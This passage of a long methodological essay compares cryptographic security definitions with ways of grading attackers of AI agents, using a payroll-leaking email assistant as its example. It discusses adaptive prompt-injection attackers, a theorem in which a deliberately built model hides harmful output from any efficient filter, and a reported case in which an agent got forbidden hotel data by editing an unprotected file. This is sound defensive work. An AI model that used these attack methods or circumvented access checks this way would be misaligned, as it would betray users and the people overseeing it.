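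Part of this gain comes from extra attempts, because the 58% is for a single try and the best results allow several. The adversary did best by having the model rewrite its task instructions after each failure instead of repeating the same attempt. Similarly, in Security Arena's history test, attackers who could learn from their failures did much better. Wei and colleagues also point out that an attacker can retry freely only if the target can be reset. A login page that locks the account after several failures may leave one real chance, so the attacker has to use its computing time to prepare.

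This experiment shows that a small budget can improve an automated attacker, but it doesn't measure how much less safe a defended agent becomes when its attacker has more compute. To measure that, a tester would have to vary the attacker's computing time while holding the number of live attempts constant.

### Which axes have controlled evidence

The evidence is cleanest for the number of attempts, because CAISI repeated the same attacks on the same agent. There is one good comparison for knowledge of the defence, the MELON result, and there are several for skill in Security Arena. The result for feedback is also strong, but it doesn't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of the attacker remembering its own messages. Each of these findings is based on a few scenarios or a single defence, so the size of the effect could be quite different for another agent.

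For context control, the only controlled comparison is the experiment on position. None of these studies gave an attacker one more channel, or moved an attacker from a tool's outputs to its description and then to its code, while keeping everything else the same. COPEX includes attacks at several of these places, but each attack is different, so the differences in success rate don't measure the value of extra access. There are no controlled comparisons here for persistence or training access.

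The gap matters when a tester compares the persistent outsider with the former contractor. For an ordinary assistant, these experiments give a rough idea of how much fifteen attempts help the outsider, but no estimate of how much the shared drive helps the contractor.

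## What does not carry over from cryptography?

More experiments could fill these gaps, but a grade for an agent would still mean less than a grade for an encryption scheme. Cryptographic grades depend on several things that agents lack, starting with a mathematical problem nobody knows how to solve.

### No hard problem underneath

A proof that an encryption scheme meets IND-CCA2 gives a reduction, a procedure for turning any successful attacker into a program that solves some mathematical problem, such as factoring large numbers. If no efficient program can solve the problem, no efficient attacker can break the scheme, even with an attack nobody has imagined. But a successful attack on an email assistant doesn't help solve such a problem, so when a red team fails to break the assistant, the result covers only the attacks the team tried.

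Many security mechanisms hold up because breaking them would take more computation than current technology can deliver. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence that falls to a cluster of GPUs running for 24 hours doesn't belong in that group. Such a defence may still deter a student who wants the answer to a homework exercise, but the GPU time needed to break it drops whenever someone writes a better attack program.

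One defence of red-teaming is that belief in cryptographic hardness also rests on failed attacks. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. People believe it because many have looked for a fast method without finding one, and such beliefs sometimes turn out to be wrong. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) describes an encryption scheme that was supposed to take at least 2⁸⁰ steps to break. Its security depended on a new problem about systems of equations. Other researchers found attacks that recovered the private key in 5 minutes for one proposed setting and 30 minutes for another.

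A cryptographic reduction bases trust in a scheme on an assumption that is easier to examine. Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, argues that people can judge a simple assumption better than a claim about a whole system. Many schemes also depend on the same few problems, so each failed attempt to solve one of these problems is evidence for every scheme that relies on it. Koblitz and Menezes quote a warning from Goldwasser and Kalai that cryptography might reach an absurd point "where the underlying assumption is that the scheme itself is secure". Agent testing is already in this position, because the assumption would have to be something like "this model ignores instructions in emails", which is the claim under test.

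The software around the model can still limit the chance of a forbidden action. *AgentSecBench* bounds that chance even if the model obeys every planted instruction it sees. Let q be the share of runs in which the planted text reaches the model, δ the chance that the model produces the forbidden output without having seen that text, and r the share of forbidden outputs that a final check misses. The chance of a forbidden action is then at most r × (q + (1 − q)δ). If q is 0.1, r is 0.05 and δ is practically zero, the bound is about 0.5%.

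But testers measure q and r on a sample of attacks. An attacker can raise q to 1 by learning which texts get past the filter, and r to 1 by learning what the final check misses. The bound becomes a guarantee only when the software removes the text or blocks the action every time, as in Dongol's proof about withdrawing tools. The objection therefore applies to the model, but not to everything a developer can build around it.

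### Percentages instead of negligible risks

A cipher can usually be made harder to break by choosing a longer key, since each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. Agents have no such setting, and the closest substitute is to add more checks. Three checks that each miss 5% of attacks would together miss only one in 8,000 if their errors were independent. But an attacker will look for a text that fools all three, so the combined miss rate could be as high as 5%.

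Concrete security answers part of this objection well, because it never required a security parameter, and 8% is as legitimate a result as 2⁻⁴⁰. Asymptotic results can also mislead people about specific parameters, a mistake that a tester who reports a plain percentage can't make. Koblitz and Menezes discuss a generator of random-looking bits whose security depends on factoring. People had concluded from an asymptotic theorem that they could safely extract 9 bits at each step with a 768-bit number. When Koblitz and Menezes put actual numbers into one of the best available proofs, the limit on the attacker's running time came out as a huge negative number, so the proof didn't guarantee security against any attacker.

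However, an attack success rate of a fraction of a percent gives much less protection when an attacker can target many users. Koblitz and Menezes point out that the classic definitions consider a single user, while a real attacker may go after many. If the chance of success against each user is ε, the chance of compromising at least one of n users is often about nε. With ε = 2⁻⁴⁰ and a million users, that is about one in a million. Team B's attacker succeeded in about 0.13% of tries. At that rate, someone who tries once with each of 1,000 users has a 73% chance of getting at least one payroll sheet, assuming the tries are independent.

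Testing also couldn't show that an agent's failure rate was negligible, even if it were. After n trials without a violation, a tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below one in a million would take three million clean trials, and showing that it is below 2⁻⁴⁰ would take more than three trillion. Even then, the result would apply only to the attackers in the test.

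### Who decides that the adversary has won?

In the encryption game, the challenger compares the adversary's guess with the coin, and in the signature game, anyone with the public key can check a forgery. The AIOracle game instead relies on a predicate for whether a result is correct, useful and harmless, which *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa et al.) states nobody can implement. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks about their next meeting and the AI answers that it is the one after the current meeting. This answer is correct but useless, and it takes a person to notice that. Users, developers and regulators may also disagree about what counts as helpful.

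An ideal predicate lets Villa and colleagues prove theorems about everything people want from an agent, but nobody can run the game as written. A tester can't measure the advantage, so they can't find out whether a real system meets the conditions of the theorems.

*AgentSecBench* takes the opposite approach and uses exact markers that a simple program can find, so it misses paraphrases. Alpay and Alpay want to limit how much the agent's response reveals about the secret in any form, but a defence that deleted exact figures from outgoing mail would get a perfect score even if the assistant wrote every salary out in words.

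A language model judge can catch paraphrases, but its mistakes then affect the measured attack success rate. In the jailbreak tests on GPT-5, one method's rate fell from 71% to 12% when three other judges had to agree.

Cryptographers have also chosen bad winning conditions. Goldreich recalls a definition under which encryption was secure if attackers couldn't find the secret key. A scheme that ignores the key and sends the message unencrypted meets this definition. Another definition required only that attackers be unable to recover the whole message, so a scheme could pass by encrypting the second half and leaving the first half readable. Better definitions solved these problems, and the winning condition remained easy to check.

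Agent testers can also use the security game for specific violations that a program can check, such as sending payroll figures to an address the user never named. They should say what the check misses, including figures written out in words. But a program probably can't check whether "the agent behaved harmlessly", even with a better definition, so the security game probably doesn't work for that claim.

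### A theorem against filters

Developers often put a filter between a model and the outside world. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptographic methods to prove that no filter works for every model, which rules out the general guarantee a cryptographer might hope for.

Their result on output filters is that, for any model M that produces no harmful outputs, there is another model, M′, with a similar running time, whose outputs are harmful under some standard of harm. No efficient filter can tell the outputs of M′ from those of M, even if the filter runs longer than the model, as long as it runs in polynomial time.

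The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. In one such puzzle, the solver must square a number t times modulo n, where n is the product of two secret primes. Suppose n is 77, the starting number is 2 and t is 10. The solver squares ten times and gets 16. The puzzle's maker knows that 77 = 7 × 11, so they also know that powers of 2 modulo 77 repeat every (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 steps. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. With a large n and an enormous t, the maker's shortcut is still fast, but everyone else must do the t squarings one after another.

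M′ encrypts a harmful message using the answer to such a puzzle. The encrypted message looks like random bits, so M′ uses it in place of the random bits a language model needs to choose its words. The resulting text therefore looks just like ordinary text from M. Applying the standard of harm then means recovering the bits, solving the puzzle and judging the hidden message.

The theorem needs three assumptions:

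- Time-lock puzzles exist.
- The judge of harm can do something that the filter can't. Ball and colleagues think of this judge as the outside world, where the consequences of an output eventually appear.
- Someone has built M′ to deceive. An outsider who can only send email can't replace M with M′.

A companion result covers malicious users, who use a puzzle to hide a harmful request in an innocent-looking prompt. A specially built model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the request, but a filter that runs much faster than the model can't detect it. Ball and colleagues concede that such a model may be contrived, but reply that in 2016 attackers stole over $60 million by exploiting what had once seemed a theoretical edge case in programs on the Ethereum blockchain. Goldreich defends contrived examples in the same way, since unrestricted chosen-ciphertext attacks also looked contrived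 before they harmed real systems.

Villa and colleagues interpret the output result as changing the model and the standard of harm together, so that the two can communicate through a channel the filter can't detect. They note that this contradicts their notion of completeness, because M′ gives harmful results even when nobody attacks it. Their theorem about a model and a checker assumes that both are complete, so the two results are compatible. But they accept that the checker may have to be about as complex as the model it checks.

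This reading is fair, but it excludes the problem by assumption. Completeness depends on the predicate that nobody can compute, so a buyer can't confirm that a model isn't M′. The theorem matters less for an outsider's attack on an ordinary model. Ball and colleagues point out that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. An email to an address the user never named is easy to recognise, so a developer can still build a filter for this leak, even though the theorem rules out one that works for every model and every kind of harm.

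### Moving targets

AES, the cipher in every web browser, has had the same design since 2001, but developers update language models at least every few months. So a test of the email assistant in March may not apply to the version that customers use in April. A new system prompt or an extra tool also changes the system.

Security definitions last longer than the systems they describe. According to Koblitz and Menezes, the standard definition of a secure signature is still the one Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest proposed in 1984. A tester can likewise keep an adversary profile and rerun the game on every new version of an agent. Rerunning it takes little work with automated attacks but a lot with human red-teaming, so the strongest tests will probably be the most out of date.

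A named grade also gives developers a target, and experiments by Nasr and colleagues show how aiming at one can go wrong. The designers of one defence, RPO, had optimised a protective prompt against earlier attacks, but two of the automated methods that Nasr and colleagues used still succeeded 98% and 96% of the time. Human participants found 265 successful attacks on the defence that marks trusted text and 178 on the one that repeats the user's request. The same types of attack worked with and without these prompt-based defences.

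Those designers had prepared for particular attacks. A profile describes powers, and if a developer makes an assistant withstand everyone who has those powers, the grade has served its purpose. The danger comes from testing with the same attack program every year. Testers can avoid this by keeping the profile and replacing the attackers, but then a result of 2% in one year isn't comparable with 2% in the next.

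Attackers can read the grades too. Koblitz and Menezes cite Brian Snow's remark that security proofs help adversaries by showing them which attacks aren't worth trying. If a company advertises that its agent did well against attacks emailed by outsiders, a sensible attacker will look for a way into the shared drive instead.

### A dispute about proofs

Some cryptographers think their field expects too much from proofs. Koblitz and Menezes (2007), in *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, argued that the theorem-proof approach of mathematics is "often of limited relevance" to the security of public-key systems. The article, first posted in 2004, caused a long quarrel. Goldreich thought the journal should publish it only as a position paper, and the editor added a preface saying it was one.

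Their 2019 review collects cases in which a proof gave false assurance. In 2009, Lindell proved the security of a method that two Bluetooth devices use to agree on a secret key. The devices exchange points on a curve, each with two coordinates, and the owner checks that both screens show the same six-digit number. Nine years later, Biham and Neumann found an attack that worked on all Bluetooth implementations. The six-digit number depended only on the first coordinates, so an attacker between the devices could set the second coordinates to zero without anyone noticing. With 25% probability, both devices then ended up with a key that the attacker knew. Lindell's proof had treated each point as a single object, so that changing either coordinate would almost certainly have made the screens show different numbers.

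The strongest grade for signatures also doesn't cover someone who creates a new key under which another person's signature is valid. In an online lottery with signed tickets, this person could claim the winner's prize. In 2015, researchers found an attack of this kind on a draft protocol for Let's Encrypt, a service that issues security certificates to websites. The developers fixed it before anyone used the protocol.

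The pattern repeated with TLS. In 2001, Krawczyk proved that its way of combining encryption and authentication was secure, but the proof left out padding. Two years later, other researchers used the padding to recover parts of messages. The designers changed the protocol, and in 2011 a new proof relied on the assumption that an attacker couldn't tell one decryption error from another. In 2013, researchers told the errors apart by measuring tiny differences in timing.

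Goldreich replied that rigour matters more in cryptography than anywhere else, because adversaries do what designers don't expect. A designer should make assumptions only about the adversary's computing power, not its strategy. When a scheme that was proved secure fails, Goldreich blames the definition, since the proof may have established the wrong thing. Barak, in a *Letter to the Editor of the Notices of the AMS*, concedes that modelling reality is an inherent difficulty for cryptography, but thinks that precise definitions, studied through proofs, are the only systematic way to improve.

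The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Koblitz and Menezes say they oppose the hype about proofs, not the proofs themselves. Goldreich also dislikes the phrase "provable security", because he thinks "provable" adds nothing. Both sides accept that many failures came from definitions that left out something real attackers could do.

That should worry anyone who wants to grade attackers of AI agents, because an adversary profile can have the same kind of gap and usually comes without a proof. But the TLS case also supports Barak. The 2011 proof stated its assumption about errors openly, with a warning that the result might not apply without it, so readers knew where to look for problems. An unstated assumption would have been much harder to find.

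### What definitions can do without proofs

In *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions*, Rogaway (2012) claims that definitions can be worthwhile even if no theorem follows. He adds that people invent definitions rather than discover them, and he suspects that definitions could change other fields too. Most of his examples come from cryptography, where theorems did follow, so AI agents are a harder test of his first claim.

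A clear claim, such as "fifteen tries, with a transcript after each," means the same thing even if no one has proved a theorem about it.

The comparison of adversary profiles carries over from cryptography in part. The order of the profiles doesn't depend on any hardness assumption, but it applies to the best possible attackers, not to measured rates.

Definitions also help people find gaps. Rogaway broke the National Security Agency's encryption scheme without a theorem, using only a definition that made it obvious what to attack. Writing out an agent's adversary row by row similarly shows that none of the five existing schemes for describing attackers includes the number of attempts.

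Cryptographic guarantees that cover untried attackers mostly do not carry over to AI agents, and neither does composition, the ability to combine guarantees about parts into a guarantee about the whole system. The bound on how often a model and its checker fail together is calculated by adding limits that hold for every attacker. A measured attack success rate of 1% for each model is not such a limit, because it shows only what two particular attackers achieved, and neither tried to fool both models at once. An agent developer therefore has to test the assembled system and retest it when a part changes, whereas a protocol designer can rely on an encryption scheme's grade without testing the scheme again.

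The lack of proofs also affects how strong the adversary in a definition should be. Rogaway's defence of unrealistically powerful adversaries depends on ciphers that withstand them and on proofs that build on those ciphers, and agents have no equivalent of either yet. If every agent fails against an all-powerful attacker, the result doesn't help a buyer choose between them. For now, a profile such as the former contractor, who has one prewritten attempt and access to the shared drive, is more useful.

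## How else could attackers be graded?

The former contractor's profile describes what an attacker can do, but not how much work the attack takes or who would bother to attempt it. Security evaluators have other ways of grading attackers that start from those questions.

### Points for effort

Governments and companies use the Common Criteria, an international standard, to certify the security of products such as smartcards. When evaluators find an attack that works, they estimate its attack potential, which is the effort it requires. The Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) adds up points for five factors:

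| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for a day or less, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to a fortnight, 4 for up to a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for two to six months, and 19 beyond that |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited or unnecessary 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
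| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

A total of 0 to 9 is Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High. The product's rating depends on the lowest-scoring attack that works. If that attack scores 21, the product withstands attackers with Moderate potential but not High potential.

Suppose an expert in attacking language models wants the payroll sheet. The expert spends three weeks on the attack, using an ordinary laptop and public information, and emails the assistant during the last week. That week of access counts as "moderate", because "easy" means less than a day. The first column below shows the scores for this attack. In the other two, a layman gets the expertise from AI and everything else stays the same.

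| Factor | Expert working by hand | Layman with a specialised AI attack program | Layman with a public AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Expertise | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 14 (Moderate) | 12 (Enhanced-Basic) | 8 (Basic) |

An attack program that takes some effort to build or buy counts as specialised equipment, so at first AI only replaces six points with four. Once anyone can use a model that does the same job, the model counts as standard equipment and those four points disappear too. If the AI also cut the work from three weeks to one, the score would be 5.

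The assistant is the same in all three columns, but its rating has fallen by two bands. This is consistent with the Common Criteria methodology, which tells evaluators to use the less demanding combination when one factor can replace another, and which mentions free attack tools that need little expertise. A rating can therefore become outdated because of progress elsewhere. By contrast, the persistent outsider's profile, fifteen emails with a transcript after each, still describes the same attacker after a new model comes out, although testing against that profile may require a stronger attack program.

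Adding the points also requires a value judgement, as adding levels on different axes does. Three months of work and "difficult" access both score 10, but a limit on emails per sender would hinder only an attacker who needs the access. According to the methodology, its values aren't mathematically proven and may need adjusting for other technologies. In its own worked example, guessing a four-digit pass number takes a layman an estimated 42 hours and scores 1, but the table seems to give 2, one point for the time and one for easy access.

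For AI agents, the most important factor missing from the basic score is the chance that an attack works, though evaluators may adjust a rating to reflect it. They could also count the targets an attacker needs. If an email works in 2% of inboxes, the attacker needs 50 inboxes on average for one success, and if it works in 0.5%, the attacker needs 200. The methodology already uses 100 copies of the product as the boundary between "moderate" and "difficult" access.

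An attacker who finds an email that works can also send it to other companies with the same assistant. Finding it may take an expert three weeks, but reusing it takes a minute and no skill. The general methodology combines both steps in one score. The smartcard version scores them separately, according to slides from GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices. Separate scores would suit prompt injection better. Standards writers have started to adapt the method to AI, and the working group ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 (2026) reports progress on a points table for image recognition by deep learning, which is used in areas such as face recognition and autonomous driving.

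### Who the attacker is

RAND, a US research organisation, grades attackers by the resources behind them. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) asks how AI developers can stop someone from stealing a trained model. It defines five categories of operational capacity (OC), which Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, use again for the theft of research ideas:

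| Category | People and time | Budget | Existing resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited professional expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer resources | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure; for insiders, access to sensitive resources |
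| OC4, standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover and other state resources |
| OC5, top-priority state operations | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

These categories form a ladder because RAND increases almost every attacker capacity from one category to the next, and each category by definition includes the capacities of those below it. RAND acknowledges that this simplifies attackers who differ in several ways. Insiders fit the ladder poorly, since a disgruntled employee belongs to OC3 even with less money and skill than a hacker in OC2. RAND groups insiders with crime syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment, but the necessary defences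 only partly overlap.

An amateur attacking the email assistant with a $1,000 budget could buy roughly 18,000 practice runs at about six cents each, the price Debenedetti and colleagues gave for AgentDojo on GPT-4o. No benchmark discussed so far gives its attacker nearly that many. Money therefore hardly limits an outsider who can practise on their own copy of the assistant. The number of emails that the company's mail system lets through probably matters more, and the OC categories don't include it.

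When AI supplies the expertise, an attack's effort score in the points table falls, but the attacker's category on this scale may rise. RAND defines each category by comparison, so OC3 covers operations roughly comparable to what ten professionals could do in several months. If an amateur can match them with a few hundred dollars' worth of AI agents, the operation arguably belongs in OC3, although the person and the budget would suggest OC1. Testers who use these categories should say how much AI help each category includes.

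RAND also objects to grading by effort, because the cost of an attack depends on what the attacker already has. People often estimate a single figure, such as $500,000 to develop a way to break into the Chrome browser, but a state agency that can reuse its existing tools and infrastructure spends much less on its next attack. The same applies to a gang that already has a good program for writing injections.

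Neither report grades attacks on agents like the email assistant. The 2024 report leaves out prompt injection unless it leads to code execution, because other injections are less likely to help anyone steal a model. For that report, security experts rated 38 attack methods from 1 to 5 by how feasible each was for each OC category, and these ratings helped determine which defences belonged at each security level. Agent testers could adapt this procedure by asking experts how feasible it is for each category to obtain a particular power, such as write access to a company's shared drive.

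Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts considered some methods feasible even for amateurs, including using exposed passwords and tricking employees. An amateur with a leaked password could edit the staff list on the shared drive, just as the former contractor can. A company should therefore consider testing the contractor's profile even if it has never employed a contractor.

### Copying a real attacker

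A tester can't learn from either method what a likely attacker would do first. Red teams in conventional cybersecurity often address this with adversary emulation, which means imitating the goals, resources and methods of a particular group or type of attacker. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue that AI red-teaming should become a branch of cybersecurity red-teaming. They want testers to build attacker profiles from intelligence about real attacks and from the system's own records, and to update the profiles frequently. Before the test, the red team and the system's owner agree on rules of engagement, which set the scope, the legal protections and what the team may not touch.

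A team that emulates a payroll-fraud gang might never write a prompt injection. If the gang usually steals passwords, the team would try to trick an employee into revealing one, then log in and open the payroll sheet directly. Even if the email assistant withstood fifteen rewritten emails from a persistent outsider, the sheet could still be easy to steal. Sinha and colleagues argue more generally that attackers look for the weakest link, whether it is a model or ordinary software.

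They support their case with a review of published work. All 99 papers on AI red-teaming described an attack on an AI component, but none reported agreeing on the scope beforehand or scanning the system for weaknesses. None of the 69 papers on cyber red-teaming described an attack on an AI component. This shows a division in the literature, but red teams inside companies may do things they don't publish.

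Some researchers would rather keep the fields apart, with separate centres for reporting AI vulnerabilities and separate rewards for finding them. They worry that cybersecurity's structure would not suit a technology that is still changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues reply that splitting the work by component misses attacks that combine software and AI. Their reply is convincing for the email assistant, where the attacker wants a file and can take any route to it, but less so for a chatbot that gives a malicious user dangerous advice, because the model's answer is itself the harm.

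Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, also want realistic attackers, but start with the product. They distinguish the model, the product built on it, and the system, which includes the product's users, staff and monitoring. They argue that red teams should test whether someone can make the product break its safety specification. For the email assistant, a team can test the rule "never send payroll figures to an address the user hasn't named", but "don't cause financial harm" is too vague to test.

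They also list questions that a realistic threat model has to answer. Some match rows of an adversary profile, such as whether the attacker can query the model repeatedly, but the profile has no row for what the attacker hopes to gain or how many attackers there are. The number matters because banning a sender stops one outsider but does little against a hundred. Wang, Knight and colleagues think attackers without access to the model's weights should get a limited number of queries, since a real company can ban them or fix the weakness. An attacker who has the weights should also be able to retrain the model, which usually takes little work and removes its safeguards.

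At the system level, a company can watch for users who repeatedly make harmful requests and ban them before they do much damage. As Wang, Knight and colleagues recognise, this works best when harm builds up over many requests. But one successful email is enough to lose the payroll sheet, and banning the sender afterwards doesn't get it back, though the provider could still protect its other customers.

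They give an example of why a success rate needs a description of the campaign. A red team that finds a working jailbreak on its first attempt and stops will report a 100% success rate. If it makes 99 more attempts and all of them fail, it will report 1%, although the model is equally vulnerable. A security game avoids this by fixing the budget in advance. If the attacker has up to 100 attempts and needs one success, the attacker wins in both campaigns.

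The main drawback of product-specific tests is that they can miss serious failures when the specification is poor. If the company never considered that employees might use the assistant to write fraudulent invoices, tests based on its specification won't count them. Wang, Knight and colleagues therefore recommend also looking for harms the specification doesn't cover. They discuss the opposing view that researchers should use shared definitions of harm to assess what AI could do to society as a whole, but object that people often disagree about what counts as harmful.

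If the emulation team playing the payroll gang fails, the company learns little about a gang with other methods, and it can't compare its result with that of a rival product that faced a different gang. Emulation is better, though, at finding attack routes that nobody had put in a profile.

### Giving the attacker the whole agent

A tester can avoid guessing how good the attacker is by assuming that the attack on the model has already succeeded. The precedent is the Dolev–Yao model, which Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao published in 1983 for analysing cryptographic protocols. In it, the attacker can read, block, alter and send any message on the network, but can't decrypt anything without the key. If a protocol keeps a secret under those conditions, it does so regardless of which parts of the network a real attacker can access.

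*The Stochastic Deputy* applies a similar idea to hotel-management software that an AI agent uses on behalf of staff. The attacker decides every tool call the agent makes, can send forged requests and may hold a valid account with few permissions. They can't forge the digital signatures on users' credentials, run code on the server or log in to the database directly. The goal is that the agent never receives data from a hotel that the user isn't allowed to see. The argument has three steps:

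1. No tool lets the agent widen the set of hotels it can read, so nothing the model writes can change that set.
2. The software takes the list of permitted hotels only from the user's signed credential, which the attacker can't forge.
3. The software adds this list as a filter to every database query, including each linked table, so every row that comes back belongs to a permitted hotel.

None of these steps depends on the model's behaviour, so the conclusion holds even for attacks nobody has thought of. It does depend on the software. All data has to pass through the filtered route, and the credentials have to list the right hotels. That list has to stay fixed during a connection, and no connection may pass from one user to another. The argument isn't a computer-checked proof, so a programming mistake could still break it.

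*The Stochastic Deputy* shows why the second step matters. In one version of its experiments, the tool accepted a hotel's number and checked that the user was allowed to see that hotel. In 41 trials, researchers asked agents for a second hotel's figures under an ordinary business pretext. The agent tried to fetch them in 26 trials, and the tool supplied them every time. In another version, the tool had no field for the hotel's number, and it never accepted such a request in 56 trials. But in 12 of these, the agent got the figures by editing an unprotected file that set which hotel the test software treated as its own. The real product uses signed credentials instead.

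However, the experiment used a stricter goal than the argument. The user was allowed to see both hotels, but the researchers counted a leak because the task concerned only one. The three steps rule out that leak only if the credential covers just that hotel.

Testing the email assistant this way requires no injections. A tester can replace the language model with a script that calls the three tools in any order with any arguments. If the mail tool accepts only addresses on the staff list, a hijacked assistant can't mail the payroll sheet to an outsider, however skilled the attacker is or however many attempts they make.

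But this attacker isn't stronger than every profile. The former contractor can edit the staff list, which an attacker who controls only the agent can't do if the agent's tools don't write to the shared drive. The company would have to move the list somewhere the contractor can't reach, or test the contractor's profile separately.

The approach also can't cover harm done through actions the assistant has to be allowed to take. For example, the assistant has to show the user a summary, so a hijacked assistant can write that a supplier has changed its bank account, and the user may then pay a fraudster. The mail tool's rules don't prevent this, because the false sentence never leaves the company. Nor do they stop the assistant from writing abuse or dangerous instructions to the user. Software can limit where text goes, but the approach doesn't ensure that text chosen by an attacker is true or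 harmless. For these harms, the tester has to find out how well the model resists, which means going back to attackers with limited powers.

### Combining them with capability grades

The four methods answer different questions, so a company can use them with capability grades without choosing one winner.

| Method | Question it answers | Use with capability grades |
|---|---|---|
| Attack potential | How much effort does the cheapest known attack take? | Score each attack that succeeds under a profile |
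| RAND's categories | What kind of organisation could do this? | Judge who could obtain the powers in a profile |
| Adversary emulation | Could this particular attacker reach the goal by any route? | Choose profiles and find missing ones |
| Maximal adversary | What is the worst that a hijacked agent could do? | Remove harms that the software already prevents |

It is probably best to start with the maximal adversary, because checking a mail tool with a script takes little effort and the result will still hold after the next model update. If the tool can't send mail outside the company, the tester can spend the red-teaming budget on the remaining harms, such as false summaries.

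Evaluators should record effort points after an attack succeeds, with the date and the AI tools available at the time, rather than add them to the profile as another axis. Two of the five factors, knowledge of the target and window of opportunity, already overlap with the axes for knowledge and attempts, so a combined grade would count them twice.

RAND's categories can help describe an attacker's skill. For example, a tester can hire one capable professional for three weeks with a budget of $10,000, which is roughly an OC2 operation. If that person plays the persistent outsider, the profile still limits them to fifteen emails with transcripts, but readers also know what kind of attacker sent the emails.

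## How would an evaluator run and report a graded test?

Suppose a company wants to give every employee the email assistant and hires an evaluator to test it first. The mail tool accepts any address, so a script standing in for a hijacked model can send the payroll sheet to an outsider. The evaluator has to find out how often an attacker with limited powers could get the real model to do the same.

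The evaluator first specifies the system to be tested, then writes the violation predicate, chooses the profiles, sets the budgets, prepares benign controls, searches for attacks, and reports the results. The evaluator should write down the first five steps before the search begins, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the results.

### The system and the violation

Fixing the system means recording the exact model version, system prompt, tools, filters and settings, and keeping them unchanged until the test ends, because small changes can matter a lot. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph to their defenders' instructions, telling them to prefer the original task when later additions contradicted it. Across six scenarios, the ASR fell from 40.7% to 25.9%. In two scenarios that depended on faked authority, the attackers won 23 of 90 battles before the change and none after it. In the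 scenario with another user's password, they won 18 of 45 battles both before and after.

The violation predicate for the assistant is whether it sent any figure from the payroll sheet to an address the user hadn't named. The evaluator also has to decide in advance how to score borderline cases, such as a message that the assistant drafts but doesn't send. In a test by Zhou and colleagues, a planted invoice note got a banking assistant to choose the attacker as the payee, but the run ended when the assistant asked the user to confirm. Their rule required a completed payment, so they counted the attack as a failure. That rule is reasonable if users read confirmation requests carefully, but otherwise it makes the assistant look safer than it is.

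The predicate should also describe something the company forbids. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (*Comparison requires valid measurement*, 2026) examined ten prompts that a published jailbreak study had counted as political misuse under OpenAI's policy. They judged that answering would clearly break the policy for only one prompt. Seven were borderline and two were clearly fine, so a high success rate on these prompts is poor evidence that a model is unsafe.

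If the evaluator uses a language model as the judge, to catch figures written out in words, its mistakes change the result:

measured rate = (share of real leaks it catches × true rate) + (share of clean games it wrongly flags × (1 − true rate))

Suppose the true leak rate is 1%, and the judge catches 90% of leaks but also flags 2% of clean games. The measured rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99, or about 2.9%. The judge's errors can also differ between systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail half the time and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. An evaluator comparing two assistants should therefore check a sample of the judge's decisions by hand for each assistant.

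### Profiles and budgets

Each employee gets a separate assistant and nobody can install skills, so the relevant profiles from those named earlier are the mass mailer, the persistent outsider and the former contractor. A contractor with fifteen tries and transcripts has the powers of all three.

Testing all 27 profiles in the earlier grid with 300 games each would take 8,100 games. Nine of those profiles allow 1,000 attempts per game, so those nine alone could involve up to 2.7 million attempts. An evaluator can do much less testing by starting with the strongest relevant profile. If that attacker never wins, the evaluator can stop. Otherwise, the evaluator tests the relevant profiles just below it, and goes further down only from those where the attacker also wins.

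The budget needs separate limits for live attempts, practice and computing time. Here the attacker gets fifteen live emails, because the company's mail system blocks a sender after that, and 1,000 practice runs on another copy of the assistant. Comparisons between attackers or systems have to use the same limits. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival. The paper's method succeeded if the best of 392 responses was harmful, while the rival got one response per request. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

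### Controls and a separate scorer

The evaluator runs each game and its benign twin the same number of times, and also records whether the assistant did what the user asked, with and without an attack. In Jain and colleagues' public competition, the median team's defence gave a helpful answer to 96.6% of ordinary requests on the first try, so a defence doesn't have to refuse much to be competitive.

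The attack program must not have access to the scorer. If it could read the payroll figures from a file on the test machine, it could put them in its own email. If the assistant then quoted that email in a reply, the scorer would record a leak even though the assistant had never opened the sheet.

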